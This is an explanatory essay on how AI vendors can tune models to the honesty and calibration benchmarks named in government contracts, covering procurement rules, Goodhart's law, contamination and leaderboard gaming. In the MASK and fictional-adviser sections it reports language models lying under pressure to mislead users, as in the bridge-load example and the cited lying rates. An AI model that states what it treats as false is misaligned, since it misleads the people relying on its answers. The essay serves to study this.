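# How AI Vendors Can Tune Models to the Honesty and Calibration Tests Named in Government Contracts

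## What does it mean to name a metric in an AI contract?

Government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private vendors. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. These models sometimes give false answers as fluently as correct ones, so an agency that plans to rely on the answers has reason to check the model before paying.

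A named metric is a specific test and score that an agency writes into a solicitation (the document that invites vendors to bid) or a contract to judge the product. The metric might be fuel consumption for a truck or a benchmark for a language model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An agency worried about false answers could name a benchmark for honesty or a measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

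The vendor usually knows which test it has to pass, and it gains from a higher score even if the model has not become more honest or better calibrated. This problem particularly matters to defense departments, which have used written performance tests to buy equipment for decades and now buy language models too.

### From solicitation to software update

Large public buyers all follow much the same purchasing steps. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, sets them out for AI. The agency decides what it needs, studies the market, issues a solicitation, tests the offers, awards the contract, supervises the work and closes the contract out. A score can decide the outcome at several of these steps.

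In the solicitation, the agency can set a minimum score on a metric or weigh the score against price and other qualities. This choice affects vendors' incentives. If the minimum is 85%, one more point lets a vendor at 84% meet it but doesn't help a vendor at 90%. If the agency weighs the score, each extra point helps any bidder.

The agency next collects evidence from the vendor. A second OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies that buy language models to request, among other things, the developer's model, system or data cards, which are summary sheets that often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own honesty or accuracy scores. OMB does not prescribe a particular test, but it lets agencies consider such disclosures when comparing offers if the solicitation provides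 for that. Hickok (2026) objects that the policy lets vendors evaluate themselves, and at this stage the buyer may indeed have a score that it did not measure.

OMB expects agencies to test the offered systems themselves before the award, as far as practicable. To do that, agencies need the right to test. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a license for an AI platform with a clause that barred any "test or review" of the system. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

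After the award, the delivered product must pass an acceptance test before the buyer accepts and pays for it. Under *Subpart 46.1* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, acceptance means that an authorized official takes ownership of goods or approves services for the government. FAR *46.102 Policy* provides that quality checks normally come before acceptance, that agencies generally reject what does not conform, and that no contract may stop the government from inspecting. Under FAR *46.501 General*, acceptance also acknowledges that the product meets the contract's quality requirements, so a buyer who complains later starts from a weaker position. The US Defense Department's supplement, in DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, likewise requires a quality program to ensure that performance "conforms to specified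 requirements". Because the official checks the product against what the contract specifies, a contract that specifies a score makes that score the requirement, whatever quality its drafters had in mind.

The regulation also permits conditional acceptance, in which the government takes a nonconforming product and the contractor must correct it by a set date. If the government conditionally accepted a language model that scored 83% against a requirement of 85%, the vendor would know the test, the gap and the deadline for closing it.

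Agencies can link payment directly to the score. OMB allows incentives based on metrics in the surveillance plan, which sets out how the agency will monitor performance, but tells agencies to consider carefully whether those metrics are tied to the outcomes they want. In a later memorandum, OMB tells agencies to mark the disclosure requirements, which can include benchmark scores, as material to eligibility and payment.

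A vendor may be tested on the same named metric several times during one contract, including after delivery, because vendors often replace their language models. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one falls short. Both memoranda exempt national security systems from their requirements, so they don't cover some of the AI that armed forces buy, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the later memorandum to those systems where practicable.

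### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness is how far what a model says is true. Honesty is how far what a model says agrees with what it internally treats as true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the difference as two conditions on any statement S:

- Truthful: if the model states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the model states S, then the model believes S.

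"Belief" here means an internal assessment that predicts how the system behaves. A model that meets the honesty condition will also be truthful if all its beliefs are true, but it can still mislead users if it has learned errors.

Suppose engineers have lowered a bridge's load limit from 60 tons to 40, but a model learned from the old manual. If it answers "60 tons" and treats that as true, it is honest but untruthful. Suppose another model answers "40 tons" whenever it is asked neutrally, but writes "60 tons" when a user asks for a briefing to persuade a convoy commander to cross. That model is dishonest, because it states what it treats as false.

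A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 70% confidence to 200 answers and 140 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level; if only 100 are correct, it is overconfident. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. If it gives 20% confidence to every answer and gets one in five right, it is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

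A buyer can check truthfulness against the world, but checking honesty requires some access to what the model treats as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that researchers can sometimes read this from a model's internal workings, and that where they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the main standard partly for this reason. They also point out that if training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They describe a spokesperson who sincerely repeats a company line that other staff know to be false. An AI product built from several components could do the same, with no component stating anything it treats as false.

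*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. This definition suits a contract because both parties can measure belief without examining the model's internals. The drawback is that they can only infer the model's internal state from its outputs.

### The tests a contract could name

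Some of the tests a contract could name are question sets that check whether answers are true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, and people were truthful on 94%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each, and grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

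MASK checks whether what a model says under pressure to lie contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues warn that developers often present truthfulness benchmarks as evidence of honesty, though these mostly measure how much a model knows. A contract that asks for an "honesty score" without naming the test can lead to the same confusion.

Calibration can be measured with expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, so an ECE of 0.05 means the two differ by about five percentage points on average. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

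Naming a test in a contract does not settle which metric applies, because one set of answers can yield several scores. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to attempt 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 44.5% and GPT-4o on 38.0%. A buyer comparing the two would therefore have preferred GPT-4o if the contract scored all questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet if it scored only attempted ones.

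MASK shows the same effect. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as the share of cases in which the model does not lie, and they don't count evasive answers as lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied in 26.6% of cases, would score 73.4% under that rule. But none of the models whose honesty rates they chart gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. A contract therefore has to specify the scoring rule as well as the questions, along with the model version, the instructions the model receives and who runs the test.

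### An invented contract

The following contract is fictional, and so are its figures. A defense ministry buys an AI adviser to answer staff officers' questions about logistics and regulations. The ministry will accept and pay for the adviser only if it meets two conditions:

1. It scores at least 85% on a public honesty benchmark.
2. It has an ECE of at most 0.05 on 1,000 questions.

Any bidder can read the benchmark's questions and scoring rule online. OMB advises civilian agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access, but the fictional ministry has not done this for its honesty condition.

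The threshold is demanding by the standard of early 2025. If the benchmark were MASK, with the scoring rule above, none of the ten models for which Ren and colleagues list lying rates would have passed. A fixed threshold also means that a small difference in score can decide whether a model passes, and chance alone can produce that difference. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger pool, an adviser with a long-run rate of 84% on that pool would reach 85% in about one draw in five, and one with a long-run rate of 86% would fail about one time in six. A careful vendor will want a margin of several points and will look for the cheapest way to get it.

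### Why buyers want a number

A number lets the ministry compare all offers on one scale. Ho and colleagues say benchmarks are popular because they are standardized, reproducible and easy to apply at scale, and Wei and colleagues call a single-number metric "of great utility, even if it is imperfect".

A number is also easier to enforce than a principle. One principle OMB asks agencies to write into contracts is that language models "shall be truthful" when users seek facts. Lawyers could argue for months over whether a model that gives some false answers has broken that rule, but they could quickly settle whether it scored 85% on a given test.

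The ministry must also be able to defend its choice. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest, for example to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency. The office checks, among other things, whether the buyer followed the criteria in its own solicitation. A published score applied equally to every bidder is much easier to defend than an evaluator's impression that one model was more candid.

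*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the Defense Department lacks standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety and should use benchmark results in award decisions. It recommends tests built around particular missions rather than broad commercial scores. Ho and colleagues are more skeptical of benchmarks in general, objecting that a fixed test cannot capture how people use a system in practice or show whether deploying it improves any outcome. There is still a case for putting a number in a contract, but both arguments affect how much a buyer should infer from it.

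### Improving, tuning and falsifying

Suppose that the vendor's adviser starts at 78% on the public benchmark. The vendor can do three different things to report 86%.

The vendor can improve the model so that, in general, the adviser less often states what it treats as false. It can also do test-specific tuning, which is any change that raises the score on the named test by more than it raises performance on equivalent unseen questions. Or it can falsify the result, for instance by altering answers before scoring or by testing one model and delivering another. The table gives invented figures for each case.

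| What the vendor does | Score if the buyer reruns the public benchmark | Score on equivalent unseen questions | Score the vendor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Improves the model | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Tunes to the test | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| Falsifies the result | 78% | 78% | 86% |

The vendor's report looks the same in the last three rows. The buyer can catch the falsified score, but not the tuned one, by rerunning the public benchmark on the delivered model. To detect tuning, the buyer needs questions the vendor has not seen. Ren and colleagues kept 500 of MASK's 1,500 examples private for a similar reason, to track whether models were overfitting to the public ones.

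A higher score will often reflect both real improvement and gains specific to the test. If a change adds eight points on the public benchmark and five on unseen questions, five of the points are improvement and three are test-specific. Tuning can also be unintentional. A developer that trains on text from the web may include benchmark questions and answers without noticing, which will raise the score. This problem is known as contamination.

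Falsifying a result is deception under almost any contract. Tuning is harder to classify, because a vendor that tunes its model to the ministry's chosen test can still truthfully certify that the model scored 86% on it. The vendor could add that the ministry published the target and offered to pay for reaching it.

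## Why does paying for a score change what the score measures?

Teaching contractors in Texarkana offered much the same defense. Around 1970 they gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. According to Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, most people found teaching the answers scandalous but disagreed about whether contractors could coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

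### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Campbell concluded from cases like this that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". So the number becomes less accurate, and the work it measures also suffers. He thought that when the US military judged units in the Vietnam War partly by how many enemy dead they counted, officers began to pursue bodies to count alongside, or instead of, aims such as control of territory. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

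Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily in the past. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a joke, and says he based it on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

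*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales might predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The relationship held only while nobody tried to use it to control births. In the same way, a benchmark score might track honesty well until a contract pays for high scores and developers start aiming at the benchmark.

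The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, about audits of British universities. She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects to get one. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse. Neither writer says how far a measure will degrade, which a buyer needs to know.

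### Four ways for a score to come apart from quality

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often confuse. It distinguishes a goal G, which the buyer cares about but cannot observe directly, from a metric M, which the buyer can observe. In the basic setup, the buyer accepts only options whose M reaches a threshold c. For the invented ministry's honesty condition, G is how honest the adviser is with staff officers, M is the benchmark score and c is 85%.

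Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. In the simplest model, M equals G plus a random error, so a buyer that picks high scores also picks lucky ones. Suppose that bidders' true honesty rates average 78%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of four points. Suppose also that the test adds random error with a standard deviation of four points, roughly what chance produces on 100 questions. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true rate of a bidder with score M is:

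78 + (M − 78) × 4² / (4² + 4²)

The fraction is one half, so half of any lead over the average is luck. A bidder that scores 86% has an expected true rate of 82%. The ministry still does better than it would by picking at random. A longer test would reduce the luck, but it would not fix a mismatch between the benchmark's questions and the ones staff officers ask. Manheim and Garrabrant consider some regressional error unavoidable with any inexact metric.

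Extremal Goodhart occurs when a buyer selects for scores in a range where the old relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A very high threshold might create the same problem for the ministry. Among models that score between 50% and 80%, the higher scorers might give staff officers more candid answers. If the ministry then demands 98% on a benchmark like MASK, whose scoring rule does not count evasions as lies, the few models that qualify might be the ones that avoid answering.

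In causal Goodhart, the buyer's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it indicates. Suppose careful developers tend to produce well-calibrated models and to make those models state a confidence figure with each answer. The ministry notices that advisers with confidence figures are better calibrated, so it orders every bidder to add them. Careless developers comply without cheating, and the ministry can no longer use the figures to tell which developers were careful. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar effect in schools, where a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two tests while lowering the correlation between those scores.

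Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In the best-known example, which may be untrue, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A vendor that the ministry pays for a benchmark score has a similar reason to train on the benchmark's questions, which is test-specific tuning.

A vendor can also exploit a metric that does not directly affect its pay. If it wants to sell a model that is cheap to run, it can test many cheap versions on the public benchmark and offer the one that happened to score best. When the ministry then selects on the score, it also serves the vendor's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this situation, where an agent exploits a metric it knows the buyer will use, as the closest to Campbell's law.

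These mechanisms can operate together, and they need different remedies. For example, adding questions to a public benchmark reduces the effect of luck on scores but does little about a vendor that trains on the questions.

### How a vendor divides its effort

Economists study the adversarial case with principal–agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work the principal cannot fully observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an agent with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, when the principal can measure some of them better than others. Paying more for an easily measured task encourages the agent to work on it, but if the tasks compete for the agent's time, it also draws effort away from the others and can leave the principal worse off. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the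 incentive on the measured one should be.

Their model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and objectively, and workers respond strongly to incentives. In the ministry's case, the measured task is answering benchmark questions honestly. The neglected tasks might include being honest in long conversations or about regulations that changed last month.

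A strong past correlation between a measure and quality is therefore not enough. Campbell gives the example of Soviet factories, where total weight and number of items were both useful summaries of output until planners made them targets. Factories with weight targets then made the heaviest items they could, such as very large nails, and those with number targets made very small ones. Economists call a measure distorted when the actions that raise it differ from the actions that create value for the party paying for the work. So a buyer has to ask what a vendor would do to raise the score, as well as whether good models have scored highly so far.

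A small calculation shows how much the cost of tuning matters. Let a be the points that a vendor gains on a benchmark through real improvement, and g the points it gains through test-specific tuning:

- Gain in score = a + g
- Cost to the vendor = a²/2 + g²/(2k)

The costs are in arbitrary units, and a larger k makes tuning cheaper. The squares mean that each extra point costs more than the last, since vendors make the easy changes first. Suppose the vendor needs to gain T points in total. At any stage, one more point of improvement costs about a, and one more point of tuning costs about g/k. If one were cheaper than the other, the vendor could save money by shifting effort toward it. The cheapest mix is therefore the one where a = g/k, or g = ka. Since a + g must equal T, this gives:

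- a = T/(1 + k)
- g = kT/(1 + k)

If the vendor needs 10 points, the results are as follows.

| k (ease of tuning) | Real improvement, a | Tuning, g | Vendor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tuning is impossible) | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The ministry sees the same 10-point gain in every row. If k is above zero, the vendor does some tuning, because the first fraction of a point gained that way costs almost nothing. Raising the target doesn't change the proportions of improvement and tuning. If T is 20 and k is 4, the vendor gains 4 points from improvement and 16 from tuning.

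The costs also affect which vendors win. At k = 4, a vendor that refuses to tune pays 50 units to reach the target, and a competitor that tunes pays 10. If the ministry awards the contract on price, the vendor that improved its model by 10 points will lose to the one that improved it by 2.

### What the calculation omits

The calculation covers a single sale, so it ignores any later consequences of tuning. Staff officers may notice that the adviser is less honest than they expected from its score, and the ministry may buy from someone else next time. Suppose each point of tuning costs the vendor an extra 3 units in expected future business, through lost repeat purchases or a worse reputation with other buyers. At k = 4, the cheapest way to gain 10 points is then 4.4 points of improvement and 5.6 of tuning. If the expected loss were 10 units per point, the vendor would not tune at all. The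 expected loss deters tuning only if the buyer can tell in use that the adviser falls short, and honesty is hard to observe.

The calculation also treats improvement and tuning as separate, but one round of training can do both. Training a model on benchmark-style questions may make it somewhat more honest elsewhere too, in which case the table exaggerates the waste. Tuning could also make the model worse at other tasks, and then the table makes the outcome look better than it is.

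Buyers have incentives too. Goodhart notes that authorities often want to show they met the targets they set, so they may overlook manipulation. A ministry official who chose the honesty benchmark and defended that choice to colleagues has little to gain from asking why the winning adviser's score rose so quickly.

Some of these effects are predictable. Steele compares Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that forecasts based on past relationships fail if they ignore how people will react to a new policy. Forecasts that include those reactions can still work. If the ministry knew that k was about 4, it could infer that about 2 points of a 10-point gain were real. But it would have to estimate k, and the vendor has little reason to help.

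### The case for naming a metric anyway

If a contract names no metric, vendors can still claim that their models are honest, and the buyer has no agreed way to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not solve this for the most advanced systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". They propose independent auditors who can choose the evaluation metrics themselves, with safeguards against gaming. They also recommend writing such audits into public procurement, with particularly strong requirements for health and defense.

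The calculation also gives some support to a buyer that names its test. A vendor with no target and no concern for its reputation would spend nothing on improvement, so even at k = 4 the ministry gets 2 points of improvement it would not otherwise have had. But it pays a lot for them, because the vendor spends 10 units to reach the target, when 2 points of improvement alone would have cost 2 units.

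A metric works much better if it is close to the real task. If the test consists of new questions from staff officers' actual work, most ways a vendor can prepare for it will also make the adviser better at the job. This makes k small in the calculation, and at k = 0.1, about 9 of the 10 points are real improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that when a quality is hard to measure, the buyer can pay a fixed price instead of rewarding the score. This works best if the vendor has other reasons to do good work, such as its reputation or the hope of a renewal. The ministry could still use a benchmark to spot problems. I expect the choice between a fixed price and payment tied to the score to depend mainly on how easily vendors can tune to the best available test.

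### Pass marks and sliding payments

The ministry's contract sets a pass mark of 85% and pays the vendor only if it reaches that mark. A contract could instead use a sliding payment that rises with each point. Low-effort tuning harms the buyer differently in each case.

When a contract sets a pass mark, the price is fixed, and tuning to the test replaces real improvement. In the table, real improvement falls from 8 points to 2 as k rises from 0.25 to 4.

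Suppose the ministry pays 2 units for each point gained. The vendor keeps improving the model until another point would cost more than 2 units, so a = 2 for any k. It tunes until g/k reaches 2, so g = 2k. At k = 0.25, the score rises by 2.5 points and the ministry pays 5 units. At k = 4, it rises by 10 points and the ministry pays 20 units. The real improvement is 2 points in both cases, but the ministry pays four times as much when tuning is cheaper.

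That result assumes that the vendor can increase both improvement and tuning at once. If the two compete for the same engineers, as tasks compete for an agent's time in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tuning can also displace improvement under a sliding payment. A vendor with a fixed budget of 10 units that wants the highest possible score would improve its model by 4 points at k = 0.25, but by only 2 at k = 4.

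Pass marks also concentrate effort near the line. When British schools were judged on how many pupils got at least a C, many focused on pupils at the border between C and D. Vendors just below 85% have a similar incentive to raise their scores, while those far below it may not bid. Cheap tuning can draw in vendors that would otherwise stay out. Suppose a vendor starts 12 points short and passing is worth 30 units to it. Closing the gap through improvement alone would cost 72 units, so the vendor wouldn't bid. At k = 4 it can close the gap for 14.4 units, with 2.4 points coming from real improvement and the rest from tuning. The vendor then qualifies, but its adviser is still almost 10 points short in real performance.

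A payment that rises with the score gives a vendor no threshold to aim for, but it rewards each extra point, even at scores so high that evasive answers may be the easiest way to gain another.

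## How much can an AI score rise without a rise in ability?

The harm that tuning does to the ministry depends on how easy tuning is. Machine learning researchers have measured parts of this by rebuilding old tests with new questions, deliberately training models on test answers, and auditing the benchmarks that AI companies cite. They found score inflation ranging from almost nothing to more than 60 points, depending on what the developer did. Most of these tests cover arithmetic, general knowledge, image recognition or programming, where it is easier to establish the right answer than whether a model is honest.

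### Test questions in the training data

Accidental contamination is hard to avoid because anyone can post a benchmark's questions and answers on the web. They might appear on the benchmark's own page, in a forum thread or in someone's copy of the dataset. If the developer's software collects one of these pages for training, the model learns to predict the answer that follows the question.

Developers' own reports suggest that test questions often end up in training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) cites Meta's analysis of its Llama 2 models, which found that more than 10% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects, were highly contaminated. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval, a programming test, was contaminated for GPT-4. When Yang and colleagues searched two large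 public training collections, they found overlap with 8% to 18% of HumanEval. A training dataset written by GPT-3.5 also contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval.

Some vendors have more access to a test than they could get from the web. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. An outsider could not have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise, though this does not show that OpenAI broke it.

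Most developers search their training data for test questions and delete the matches. They usually look for long runs of identical text, such as 13 words or 50 characters in a row, so they miss reworded questions. Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from training on those. They had a strong language model paraphrase each test question, ran a standard search on the paraphrase, and asked for another if the search caught it. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained small models on the paraphrases and gave them the original test.

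| Model | Test | Score before | Score after training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8k (school arithmetic) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Translating the questions also worked. After training on a Chinese version of MMLU, the 13B model scored 80.9% on the English one. These gains came from deliberate cheating, since the models trained on the whole test, and did so 16 times for MMLU. Accidental contamination usually involves fewer questions and less repetition. But the experiment was cheap, and a vendor that did the same with a public honesty benchmark could truthfully tell a buyer that a standard search had found no test questions in its training data.

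### The best of 27 variants

A vendor can also raise its score without training on a single test question. Suppose it builds 27 versions of its adviser with slightly different training settings, and each would answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a test of 1,000 such questions, chance moves each version's score up or down. The standard error, which is the typical size of that movement, is:

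√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 points

The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring variant therefore scores about 82.5%, although it is no better than the other 26. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. It is about 0.7 points with two variants, 1.9 with ten and 3.2 with a hundred.

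As with other tuning, rerunning the same test will not reveal the inflated score, because the lucky variant suits those 1,000 questions. Its score falls back to about 80% only on new questions.

A few points can decide whether an adviser near the pass mark passes. One that would answer 83% of questions correctly in the long run has about a 5% chance of reaching the ministry's 85% pass mark on a 1,000-question test. If the vendor tries 27 independent variants with the same long-run accuracy, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%.

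Real variants are not independent, though, because they learn from much the same data and tend to miss the same questions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image-recognition models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of pictures, against the 62% expected from models with the same accuracy and unrelated errors. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, because (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.6.

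Luck that all the variants share moves their scores together, so the vendor gains only from luck that differs between them. This multiplies the expected gain by √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63, reducing it from 2.5 points to 1.6. Versions of a single model are probably more alike than models from different laboratories. If they agreed on 95% of questions, the gain would be about one point.

The calculation also assumes that the variants are equally good. If some are better than others, a vendor that picks the top scorer gets some real quality along with the luck, and the formula for regressional Goodhart gives the proportion of each.

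### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and AI companies cite their rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several unreleased models at once and publish only the score they liked. The researchers collected sample contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

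To see how much private testing can help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other companies' models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is small and well within the margin of error of roughly 20 points on each score. A model rated 17 points higher would win about 52% of head-to-head votes. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

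Each variant on the Arena gets its own visitors and votes, so luck is closer to independent across variants than it is on a fixed set of questions. A margin of error of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points from luck alone. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of picking the best variant when variants differ in quality, but they give it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the advantage exists than of its size. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much Llama 4 gained.

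Private testing on Arena also gives companies the requests that visitors type, which they can train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model (gave it further training on chosen examples) with a fixed training budget. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. The model was tuned to the test without any leaked questions, because the training data only resembled the test.

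Most of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they say they began to have doubts when the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. Anyone allowed to submit two models could repeat the identical-copy experiment, so readers don't have to trust the researchers' motives to accept its result. The claims about which companies the site favored depend more on the researchers' own sampling.

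### Prompts, settings and substitute models

The same model can get different scores depending on how the tester runs it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) gave every model the same prompt. They warn that their scores are sometimes lower than the ones developers report, because developers can choose the prompt that suits their model. They also raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because some models ran out of room before reaching an answer. Their scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer, so a model that gave the right answer but wrote another number after it could get no credit.

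Changing such settings raises the score without changing what the model can do, but the higher score is not always misleading. If the length limit cuts off correct solutions, lifting it makes the score more accurate. The change becomes test-specific tuning when the vendor runs the test with a prompt written for the benchmark but delivers the product with a different one.

The software around the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI, an AI research organization, reports on its results page *SWE-bench Verified* that it substantially upgraded its test software for that programming benchmark in February 2026. It runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A contract that named only the benchmark would not specify the test software or the number of tasks.

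A company can go further and test different models on different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is one person's account, without figures. Singh and colleagues add that the Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one customers could use.

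### Why do scores fall on new questions?

The obvious way to measure inflation is to write new questions like the old ones and see how far the score falls. But a fall can have several causes, and only some of them are the vendor's doing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split it into three parts. With scores written as percentages correct, the split is:

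Old score − new score = (old score − true rate on old-style questions) + (true rate on old-style questions − true rate on new-style questions) + (true rate on new-style questions − new score)

The "true rate" is the score a model would get on an unlimited supply of questions of that style. The first bracket covers tuning, contamination and the luck of selection. The second covers differences between the two sets of questions, since the new ones may be harder, or faulty, with wrong answer keys or unfair marking. The third is chance, which a tester can reduce by writing more questions.

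Recht and colleagues studied image recognition, where researchers had spent about a decade trying to beat each other's scores on the same test pictures. In theory, this much reuse should have made the scores unreliable. If a developer chooses k models in advance and scores them on n questions, the error in the scores scales roughly as √(log k / n), so the number of models hardly matters. If the developer uses each result to decide what to try next, for instance by combining the variants that happened to do well, the error can scale as √(k / n), and ten times as many trials can triple it.

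The team rebuilt two famous tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original instructions and drawing pictures from the same sources. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking barely changed. That model came third on the new test, and the one that had been fourth came first. For ImageNet, a straight line described the relationship well:

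New score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2 points

Since the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. The later models, which had been through the most trials, lost the least accuracy on the new test, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were somewhat harder, partly because small differences in how workers had checked the labels had large effects. Average accuracy differed by as much as 14 points across three versions of their new ImageNet test, all with correct labels.

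Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in the method used to match the new ImageNet test's difficulty to the old one's. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. Tuning to the old pictures could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the tests.

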